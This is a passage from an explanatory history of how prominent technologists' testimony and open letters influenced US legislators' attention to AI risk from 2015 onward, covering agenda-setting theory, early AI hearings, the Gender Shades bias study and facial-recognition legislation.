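# How testimony and open letters from prominent technologists affected legislators' attention to AI risk, 2015 to 2026

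## How a warning can change what legislators attend to, and how to tell

Since 2015, people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly warned legislators about it. Some run AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Others are researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, or former employees who spoke about their company's conduct after leaving. They have testified in public, talked to legislators in private and signed open letters. The term "prominent technologist" covers anyone known for building or studying AI whose name draws attention to a warning.

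It is harder to show that the warnings worked than to show that anyone heard them. Political scientists use "legislative agenda" to mean the problems that legislators are giving serious attention to at a given time, and "agenda-setting" to mean the process by which some problems get that attention and others do not. They distinguish the agenda from the laws that legislators pass. A problem can stay on the agenda for years without producing a law.

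The warnings concern three main kinds of risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, of people losing control over AI, or of human extinction. Labour risk is the risk that AI removes jobs or lowers wages faster than workers can adjust. Bias means that an automated system treats some groups systematically worse than others, or is less accurate for them, as when face-recognition software misidentifies dark-skinned women more often than light-skinned men. These risks call for largely different remedies. For example, a law that makes companies test their models for weapons knowledge doesn't help workers who lose their jobs to AI, so it matters which risk legislators mean when they say they are worried about AI.

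### Hearings, briefings, roundtables and open letters

| | Who calls it | Who picks the speakers | What goes on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A committee of the legislature | The committee | Written statements, testimony and answers, usually in public |
| Private briefing | A legislator, or the technologist who asks for a meeting | Whoever arranges it | Usually nothing, beyond what participants say later |
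| Roundtable | A committee or an informal group of legislators | The organisers | Anything from a full transcript to a short summary |
| Open letter | Its authors | The authors, and whoever agrees to sign | The text, the date and the signatures |

Hearings leave the best record, but technologists have the least control over them. Nobody has a right to testify before Congress. A Senate witness needs an invitation, usually a letter from the committee's chair, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. Except on the Appropriations Committee, minority-party senators can insist on at least one day with witnesses they choose. They rarely invoke this rule formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness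 list. Committees may also schedule celebrity witnesses' testimony to attract media coverage, according to the guide.

Roundtables are less formal than hearings. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" because he thought ordinary hearings were insufficient for AI. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists the planned topics, which ranged from the workforce to "doomsday scenarios". VentureBeat reported that the organisers closed the first forum to the press and the public and promised a readout afterwards. A readout gives a historian far less to compare with a later bill than a transcript does.

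Technologists can publish an open letter without an invitation. They choose its wording and timing, and can release it within days of an event that alarms them, but they cannot control whether any legislator reads it.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

The best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which set out to explain policymaking when, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis put it, there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Kingdon described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists whom the public seldom sees work on proposals, and those that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who must vote for them. The politics stream consists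 of the national mood, interest groups and the party balance in government. Occasionally the three streams come together and action is possible for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window.

Most policy windows go unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before officials can develop a solution from scratch, so someone must have prepared one beforehand. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. In a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, he wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

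If Kingdon is right, a famous witness mainly affects the problem stream, meaning which problems legislators take seriously. Testimony can make senators worry, but it doesn't give them a drafted bill or a majority. A witness who only raises alarm should therefore produce a burst of talk that soon fades. A witness who testifies when a bill has already been drafted may look far more influential to outsiders than he was.

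Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policy hardly changes from year to year, but some of it then changes a great deal at once. Their explanation is that attention is scarce. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how a government handles thousands of issues at the same time by leaving each to a small community of specialists, while Congress as a whole and the president can take up only one or a few. As long as everyone shares a favourable picture of a subject (its "policy image"), the specialists keep control and changes stay small. If the image turns bad, outsiders get involved, press coverage follows and draws in more outsiders, and policy can change sharply. Civilian nuclear power had an image of economic progress and technical expertise until opponents raised images of danger and environmental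 damage, and the specialists' control of policy began to collapse. A technologist who tells a committee that AI could kill people is trying to change AI's image in the same way.

Baumgartner and Jones's account of American crime policy shows how hard it is to credit anyone with causing a burst of attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with data on all three trends, Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors concluded that nobody could say which was the primary cause, because each reinforced the others. The effect of a single witness during such a burst would be even harder to isolate. The theory also gives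 a reason to look beyond Washington, because a campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in a state.

Thomas Birkland studied the events that set off such bursts. Kingdon had used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience, and Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's own definition, which dates from 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. An open letter with enough famous signatures might count as a powerful symbol in Kingdon's sense, but neither a letter nor a hearing meets Birkland's definition, since both are planned and neither does harm. The technologist's role is then to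 interpret such events when they happen. An event gives advocates better arguments, and legislators may want someone they trust to explain what went wrong.

Even a real disaster does not guarantee new policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Public anger at the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the two sides already disagreed sharply. DeLeo and Taylor's group add school shootings, which regularly draw attention but do not often lead to new policy. They also cite research finding that one-off events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that experience has to build up first.

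Officials usually learn about slower harms through statistics, which can include job losses and auditors' measurements of biased decisions. For most of the period since 2015, there was no casualty count or past disaster to demonstrate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so legislators' attention to it probably depended more on expert warnings.

An issue frame is a way of describing a problem that implies what matters about it and who should fix it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Broad statements about ethics were common, but the events and statistics in the documents overwhelmingly concerned economic gain and rivalry with other countries. Most of the proposals were for research money, access to data and more skilled workers. When ethical aims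 did reach the proposals, their purpose often changed, so that trustworthy AI became a means of getting consumers to adopt it. Schiff suggests that privacy fared better than inequality partly because it seemed to have a technical fix. A warning can also end up serving a different purpose, because a senator who hears that a technology is dangerously powerful may conclude that the United States must have it before China does.

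### Why influence is hard to show

The chief difficulty is selection, since committees may hold hearings on subjects that already have their attention. A Congressional Research Service (2009) checklist for Senate staff recommends a memorandum to the chair before a hearing, covering why the hearing is needed, its expected outcome, possible witnesses and political considerations. One of the outcomes it lists is "preparation of legislation", so a chair may have decided to write a bill before any witness testifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that the decision to hold a hearing already indicates that the committee thinks the subject worth its time. No rule requires a bill to draw on the testimony.

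A committee chair who already wants to regulate AI might invite a famous scientist who will say that AI needs regulating, seat him where the cameras are, and introduce her bill a month later. The transcript would make it look as though he had persuaded her. He may still have mattered, perhaps by winning over her colleagues or giving them political cover, but the order of events can't show whether he did.

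Committee chairs select witnesses but not open letters. The effect of a letter is still hard to isolate, because the same event can prompt both the letter and a hearing. For example, a startling new AI model can alarm researchers and senators in the same month. If the researchers publish a letter and the senators schedule a hearing, the letter may seem to have caused the hearing when the model caused both. Random assignment would settle such questions, and researchers have run randomized experiments on legislators, but nobody can randomly assign Senate hearings.

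### Four outcomes and five tests

Much disagreement about influence comes from lumping together effects of very different size. Four need separate treatment.

- Talk: hearings, speeches, questions to ministers or officials. Researchers can count it. DeLeo and Taylor's group, for instance, used entries in the *Congressional Record*, the published account of what members say on the floor, to track attention to disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020.
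- Bills introduced: any member of Congress can introduce one, and most die in committee. A bill shows that somebody cared enough to have a text drafted.
- Bodies created: a testing institute, an advisory commission, a special committee. A president or prime minister can often set one up without a new law. As Baumgartner and colleagues observe, new institutions stay in place after public interest has gone, so a body can outlast the scare that produced it.
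- Laws enacted: these bind people, and they are the hardest to get. Some do little all the same. Many laws that follow a disaster, DeLeo and colleagues note, only send more money to existing programmes.

A witness may greatly affect what legislators talk about without affecting the laws they pass. Five tests help distinguish influence from coincidence for any of the four.

The obvious place to start is timing. Attention has to rise after the warning, and faster than it was rising already. Hearings take weeks to arrange, so if one opens five days after a letter, the staff had almost certainly begun planning it before the letter came out. (An earlier private briefing can upset this reasoning, which is one reason to find out about briefings.)

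The next test is how closely the drafters' text matches the technologist's proposal. Shared words such as "safety" and "transparency" are almost no evidence of influence, because everyone uses them. A shared odd detail, such as an unusual numerical threshold or a peculiar power for a new agency, is better evidence, though both sides may have copied it from a third party.

Legislators' own statements are useful evidence if read with some suspicion. Politicians have an incentive to credit a Nobel laureate rather than a lobbyist, so public praise for testimony is weak evidence that it influenced them. The evidence is stronger when a member says the testimony made her drop a position she had taken publicly.

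Researchers can compare places or issues that had a famous witness with those that did not. If a legislature that heard from nobody famous passes much the same bill in the same year, the famous witness was probably not necessary for the other legislature to pass its bill.

The remaining question is whether a rival cause alone would have been enough to shift legislators' attention, such as a disaster, a change of majority after an election, lobbying by companies, fear of a foreign competitor, or a swing in public opinion.

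Good timing alone establishes very little about whether a warning influenced legislators. Comparing legislatures and ruling out rival causes are the best ways to tell influence from coincidence, but the evidence for these tests also tends to be the thinnest, because few legislatures closely resemble each other and several things usually happen at once.

### An invented case

Suppose the founder of a famous AI company testifies to a state senate committee on 10 March. He says AI could help terrorists make a pathogen, and he asks for a state office that would test each new model for 90 days before release. On 2 May the committee's chair introduces a bill to create such an office, with the same 90-day test. In June the committee approves the bill six to five, but the full senate never considers it.

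The chair had already promised an AI bill in her January newsletter, so the founder did not put the subject on her agenda. Both he and her staff had read a model bill with the 90-day test, which a university law clinic had published the previous autumn, so the clinic probably explains the match. The chair calls the testimony "chilling", but this is weak evidence of influence because she could say it without changing anything she did. The stronger evidence is another senator, who wrote an article against regulating AI in February, votes for the bill in June, and says that the founder's answers changed her mind. The margin is one vote, so hers decides the result.

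A senator in a neighbouring state with the same party balance also introduced the clinic's bill. No famous witness appeared, and the bill failed in committee. That fits the idea that the founder helped his bill advance, though a single neighbouring state is weak evidence. The senator who switched might also have done so without hearing any testimony, because in May hackers used AI to shut down the computers of a hospital in her district.

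The founder therefore gets no credit for the bill's introduction. He gets some for the committee vote, though nobody can work out how much, and none for a new body or a law, because neither came about. The transcripts might still show that he changed which AI risk senators discussed. He would have a fair claim to that if they had asked mostly about biased hiring software before March and mostly about pathogens afterwards, and the change began before the hospital attack.

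## 2015 to 2018: the first warnings reach American lawmakers

### Two open letters, neither addressed to Congress

The first well-known warning of the period was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter published that January by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. But the letter was mild. It predicted huge benefits from AI and called for research on how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Early signatories included Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor at Berkeley; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; all three founders of the AI company DeepMind; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

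The signatories wanted research, and on 15 January one of them, Musk, announced $10 million for research grants. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, reported the announcement at the time.

In the second letter, released on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers went further and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that a military AI arms race was a bad idea. By the Future of Life Institute's later count, 20,171 people signed, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. But the signatories were addressing diplomats. *Communications of the ACM* (2015), a computing magazine, reported that they were urging the United Nations to support a ban, and that the AI researcher Toby Walsh hoped to "help move the UN talks along".

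Neither letter gave a national legislature anything to vote on. When House members wrote about autonomous weapons in 2018, they drew a very different conclusion from the one the signatories wanted.

Some politicians were hearing the same worries in private. In her memoir *What Happened* (2017), Hillary Clinton recalled that every visit to Silicon Valley during her 2016 presidential campaign left her more alarmed about AI. Her staff feared that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and she wrote that maybe she should have. If her account is right, technologists had persuaded a major-party presidential candidate that the danger was serious, but voters heard almost nothing about it.

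### The Senate's first AI hearing

Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it as head of the Senate Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, reproduces his opening statement. Cruz compared AI to the assembly line and the Internet, cited a forecast that it could double economic growth rates, and warned that ceding leadership to China or Russia could have implications for national security. He ended by mentioning "potential threats" without listing them.

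Horvitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University and Steve Chien of NASA testified. Horvitz and Brockman had links to the people giving the warnings. Horvitz had signed the January 2015 letter, and Musk and Sam Altman chaired OpenAI, which was then a non-profit research company. A senator might have expected Horvitz or Brockman to press the case that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

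In his prepared statement, Greg Brockman first asked for research money, noting that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015. He then asked for public contests and better measurement of AI's progress. Safety came third, together with security and ethics. He pointed out that engineers had built the Internet with security as an afterthought, and he wanted AI developers to address these issues earlier. To that end, he asked for a government subcommittee to meet with companies and tell them what to monitor. He proposed no limits on AI development and did not mention extinction.

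In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) listed seven challenges, beginning with jobs. The second was safety, by which he mostly meant that self-driving cars, surgical assistants or weapons might fail in conditions their designers had not foreseen. He gave one sentence to the fear that systems might modify themselves, and treated it as a research topic. He said more about bias, warning that the models judges used in bail decisions could amplify prejudices in the data. He wanted public research funding, and thought formal industry standards might make sense later if they didn't impede innovation.

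Horvitz signed the January letter but did not share Musk's fears. The day before the hearing, Gizmodo pointed out that he had told the BBC in 2015, about the prospect of people losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The letter was so mild that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it.

Cruz raised the subject by asking whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online", meaning the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Route Fifty (2016), Horvitz replied that there was a lot of Hollywood hyperbole and that nothing like Skynet was near, but he thought it useful to work out early how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Cruz also asked whether Musk was right that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon". The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*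 (2016) describes a panel that saw no imminent threat but agreed it was time to start thinking about such issues. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants".

Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", quoted in The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He preferred to start with questions people could already answer. His range was honest, but it gave senators little reason to act soon. The panel treated legal liability for AI's mistakes as more pressing.

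The senators' other questions were about workers and rivals. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how the United States could win the "talent war". Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, cited Musk for a different prediction. Riley's *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* quotes Nelson telling the panel that Musk expected robots to take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Nelson asked. Musk's name carried weight with both Nelson and Cruz, but only Cruz used it to ask about catastrophe, and he asked partly as a joke.

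### Musk's speech to the governors

Musk himself warned about AI on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Governors propose and sign state laws, though they are not legislators. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) described him as unusually subdued.

Musk had come mainly to help launch an initiative on energy and transport, rather than to talk about AI. Brian Sandoval of Nevada, the association's incoming chairman, had invited him. Rindels notes in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that Nevada had given Tesla a $1.3 billion incentive package for a battery factory. Musk gave his AI warning in public, but he also met several governors privately. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that those talks touched on state laws against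 carmakers selling directly to customers.

AI came up when Sandoval asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said that they would eventually do everything better than people, but he quickly turned to "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". According to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, he argued that regulators are normally set up years after bad things happen and the public protests. Society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft and drugs because each accident harmed only some people, but he thought that waiting that long with AI would be too late. He also said that a regulator had to restrain all companies at once, because a competitor would crush any company that slowed down on its own.

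Seven governors then asked questions from the floor. Two asked about AI, and the others asked about solar panels, car hacking, petrol prices, Tesla's share price and NASA. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked what leaders should do about AI. Doug Ducey, an Arizona Republican who had cut regulations in office, said he was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", and asked what they would involve besides slowing down. Musk proposed a regulatory agency that would first gain "insight" into what AI companies were doing. He said safety rules would come later but didn't describe any. Three weeks later, Korosec (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* that Musk was still emphasising study first.

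In an interview published by Spokane Public Radio, *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hickenlooper said "you could have heard a pin drop" during the speech, and that he had thought about it more than anything else at the meeting. He suggested that governors from both parties work on solutions together. But Sandoval's initiative ended a year later with two roadmaps for governors, described in the National Governors Association's *NGA Releases Roadmaps for Governors on Transportation and Energy Innovation* (2018). They dealt with transport and energy, the subjects Sandoval had chosen before Musk spoke.

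In Kingdon's terms, Musk had presented the governors with a problem but almost no policy. Ducey's question made this clear, and even a governor who fully agreed with the warning would have left without a draft bill.

### A bill, a white paper and a resolution

Five months after the speech, members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act in the House and Senate. Its sponsors wanted the Commerce Department to set up an advisory committee of 19 voting members, which would report within 540 days. The House text, U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), lists four priorities for the committee: investment and global competitiveness, workforce changes, unbiased AI, and privacy.

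The committee would have studied whether AI would displace workers or create work, and how to retrain people. Two of its seats would have gone to labour organisations. It would also have studied bias by examining how developers select training data, who the developers are, and where they deploy their systems. At least two members would have come from civil liberties or civil rights groups.

The word "safety" does not occur in the bill. The drafters defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as capable as a person across a wide range of behaviour, and they wanted advice on its development. But the listed topics do not include loss of control or mass harm, and a worried member could have raised either only under a final catch-all for "such other matters" as the committee thought appropriate. The title of the sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's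 *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), suggests their purpose.

The bill never became law. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after its referral to committee.

In the House, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led a series of subcommittee hearings on AI starting in February 2018. In September they published a white paper, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), which took its title from the subtitle of a *Terminator* film but called AI an immature technology. HPCwire reported that the paper limited its conclusions to "narrow" AI, such as translation software and self-driving cars, and set general AI aside. This excluded most of what Musk had warned about.

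Hurd and Kelly warned of more effective cyberattacks and urged the government to prepare for ways that AI could hurt people, according to the summary of their section on malicious use in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence*. They also wanted AI systems to be "accountable and inspectable". In a passage that SecureWorld (2018) quotes, they argued that losing American leadership could make it harder to keep military AI within humanitarian law, because Russia and China had paid little attention to the ethics. Their fear of the United States falling behind differed from the concern of the July 2015 signatories, who had wanted to prevent an arms race.

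California's legislators came much closer to adopting a warning. In January 2017, researchers, economists and philosophers met at Asilomar, California, and produced 23 principles for AI. Most of the principles concern research practice and ethics, but the longer-term ones include planning for catastrophic and existential risks. Musk, Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed them. In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican assemblyman, introduced ACR 215, a resolution endorsing all 23. The State Senate passed it unanimously on 30 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

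The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) was easy to vote for because it expressed the Legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" and placed no duty on any company or agency. In 2023 legislators considered a virtually identical measure, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as expressing "continued support".

### How much the warnings explain

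ACR 215 is the measure most likely to have resulted from the warnings. The resolution endorses the technologists' own list of principles, so the wording matches completely. When Kiley introduced it, he explained his choice to Techwire, a Californian news service, by saying that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. He was promoting the measure, so this doesn't prove that the names had changed his own mind, but he evidently thought they would help persuade his colleagues. More than 60 Assembly members became co-authors. The prominent signatories probably deserve credit for the resolution, though it was only a statement of support.

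The case that the letters prompted the Senate hearing is much weaker. The hearing took place 22 months after the first letter and 16 months after the second. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, was a more immediate trigger. In it, officials judged human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The letters could still have had an indirect effect through the executive branch. In his testimony, Horvitz cited a talk he gave in June 2016 at a meeting on AI safety and control held by the White House science office and Carnegie Mellon. By the time Cruz's subcommittee took up the subject, however, the witnesses were mainly asking for research money.

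The timing of the FUTURE of AI Act fits Musk's speech better, and an advisory committee would have given the government some of the "insight" he wanted. But legislators often propose studying an issue when they are unsure what else to do, and Brockman had already asked the Senate for government monitoring of AI. The bill contains nothing as distinctive as Musk's proposed regulator, which could make companies pause.

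Musk and Hawking had made extinction the most famous worry about AI, but the bill left it out and included several lines on bias. The people campaigning about bias were less famous. EPIC's *algorithmic transparency policy* (2017) describes the civil liberties group's campaign for transparent algorithms, which had run since 2015 and included warnings to Congress. Bias had other advantages, since courts were already using the software and Horvitz had given senators an example. Even so, this rough comparison counts against the idea that a famous name was enough to put a risk into a bill.

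Congress discussed AI mainly in terms of competition with other countries, followed closely by jobs, with bias third. Lawmakers' interest in competition and jobs can be explained without technologists' warnings. Cruz opened the hearing by discussing China's investment in AI. The hearing took place three weeks after a presidential election, and Nelson reminded the witnesses that job losses had been "a big topic" in the campaign, as Riley reported. He also asked what would happen to truck drivers who did not want to retrain for computer work.

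## 2018 to 2022: bias, jobs and national security gain ground

Congress spent less time on bias than on foreign competition or jobs in its first discussions of AI. Bias became harder to ignore in February 2018, when two researchers published a paper measuring how much worse commercial software worked on some faces than on others.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had found that some face-analysis software did not detect her unless she wore a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research decided to test products that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The photographs researchers normally used for such tests showed mostly light-skinned people, and dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one US government collection.

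Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, therefore assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and were near one end or the other of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of faces that each product got wrong.

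| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three products had an overall accuracy between 88% and 94%, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the sample, accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors.

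Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one else. The researchers left open whether skin colour itself caused the errors or whether the companies had trained the software on too few faces with similar features and styles of dress.

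The study tested how well software guessed a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are. This limitation mattered for policy because police want the software for recognising people. Amazon made this objection when Buolamwini later found similar errors in one of its products.

### Buolamwini's testimony

Buolamwini, who had by then founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, presented her results to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 22 May 2019. According to the hearing transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), she warned that misidentification could lead to false arrests. She asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until scientists had shown that the technology was mature.

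Republicans were as alarmed as Democrats. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, called for a "time out". Mark Meadows, a North Carolina conservative, told the witnesses they had hit "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together" and offered to work on legislation.

Members of both parties agreed that something was wrong, but their worries differed somewhat and they did not agree on what a law should fix. Jordan acknowledged that the mistakes fell disproportionately on African Americans, but he asked mainly about the FBI, which could search driving-licence photographs from some 18 states though no elected official had approved this. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he was worried about software that worked "100 percent of the time". More accurate software would shrink the gap that Buolamwini had measured but make Massie's problem worse. Buolamwini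 also thought that accurate systems could be abused.

The committee was already interested in facial recognition before Buolamwini testified. Its members had heard in 2017, before *Gender Shades* came out, that the technology misidentified women and minorities more often. The issue mattered personally to the chairman, Elijah Cummings, who had walked the streets of Baltimore during the 2015 protests over Freddie Gray's death and later learned that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also spent about $12 to run photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which falsely matched 28 of them, including three members of the committee, to police mugshots.

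The study shaped testimony at the hearing. Cedric Alexander, a police veteran of 40 years who doubted that a complete moratorium was the answer, quoted its error rates as fact. His acceptance of the numbers, as a witness on the other side, is better evidence of the study's influence than praise from a member who already agreed.

A month later Buolamwini appeared before the House Science Committee and proposed a 0.5% tax on the revenue of six large technology companies to pay for independent research. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, asked in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for compulsory impact assessments before companies or agencies use AI systems, and for limits on trade secrecy.

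The third outside expert was Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. OpenAI had been founded partly out of concern about advanced AI, but Clark's opening statement described products that failed people with dark skin or strong accents and did not mention losing control of AI. He thought the technical faults would be easier to address than the social questions, such as whom the systems would "help or surveil". The committee's chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, mentioned "hostile terminators" only as characters in films. The executive branch showed a similar lack of interest. Schiff found that the warnings of Musk and Hawking were "hardly present" in federal strategy documents.

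### The bills fail and the cities act

Three Democrats, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker in the Senate and Yvette Clarke in the House, had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission to make large companies check their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and risks to privacy. Whittaker's request in June closely resembled the bill but came too late to have inspired it. The idea may have reached the drafters through a framework for impact assessments that AI Now published in 2018. The bill died in committee. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022 and it died again.

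The evidence of bias in facial recognition grew stronger while Congress deliberated. In December 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, published tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, they tested how well software judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Results varied widely by developer, and some algorithms from Asian companies did about as well on Asian faces as on white ones. Amazon's objection to the earlier research was now a weak argument against the general finding.

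The Oversight Committee held its third hearing on facial recognition in January 2020. Carolyn Maloney, who had become chair after Cummings died, promised to introduce and mark up "common sense" legislation "in the very near future", according to City & State New York's *Maloney dives headfirst into facial recognition*. A memo by the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says Jordan also wanted a bipartisan bill.

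Congress never passed one. By the end of March the COVID-19 pandemic had taken over its agenda, Jordan had moved to lead the Republicans on another committee, and Meadows had left to become President Trump's chief of staff.

In June 2020 a group of Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology until Congress explicitly allowed it, and withheld some grants from states and cities that did not impose similar limits. One sponsor, Ayanna Pressley, had attended the May 2019 hearing, where a Georgetown University witness pointed out that police forces had bought most of their systems with federal grants. That testimony could plausibly have influenced the grant provision, although Congress often attaches conditions to grants. A more immediate cause was the public reaction to police conduct. George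 Floyd's murder by a police officer in May had set off protests across the country, and the day before the sponsors announced the bill, the press reported that Detroit police had arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, because of a false match. The bill never left committee, and neither did a second version in 2021.

Cities moved much faster. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, eight days before Buolamwini testified to the House. Carson noted in *At House hearing, lawmakers want answers on facial recognition from TSA, FBI* that Somerville, Massachusetts, had adopted a moratorium by the time the Oversight Committee held its second hearing in June. Oakland, Berkeley, Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans by the end of 2020.

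Councillors therefore did not need famous testimony in Washington to act. They may well have needed the research, though. Alexander told the House that San Francisco was considering a ban because the skin-colour bias was so serious. Councillors also had an easier job than Congress, since a city council can restrict its own police force by a simple vote, and local ACLU branches were lobbying for such restrictions. The campaigners had a draft ready and took it to places where they could win. By May 2019, 13 localities already required a public process before officials could deploy new surveillance technology.

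### Jobs: agreement to study the problem

Witnesses on automation were less alarming than Musk had been. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, testified to a House Science subcommittee in September 2019. He and his colleagues had found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations, but all of them in almost none. That finding points towards retraining people and reorganising their work, and gives legislators little reason to expect sudden mass unemployment. Unemployment that month was 3.5%, the lowest for about fifty years, which gave them even less reason to expect it.

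The best-known bill, the AI JOBS Act, would only have required the Labor Department to report on which occupations AI would expand or shrink, and on what data it would need to determine this. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in January 2018. It died in committee, as did the new version Soto introduced in 2019.

Congress eventually ordered a similar study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, as part of a larger law that took effect in January 2021. Brynjolfsson co-chaired the panel, which published its report in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

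### The National Security Commission on AI

Stefanik had more success with a bill she introduced in March 2018 to create a national commission on AI and security. That summer Congress wrote the commission into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the annual defence policy law. A legislator had therefore put the subject on the agenda before any of the commissioners took their seats.

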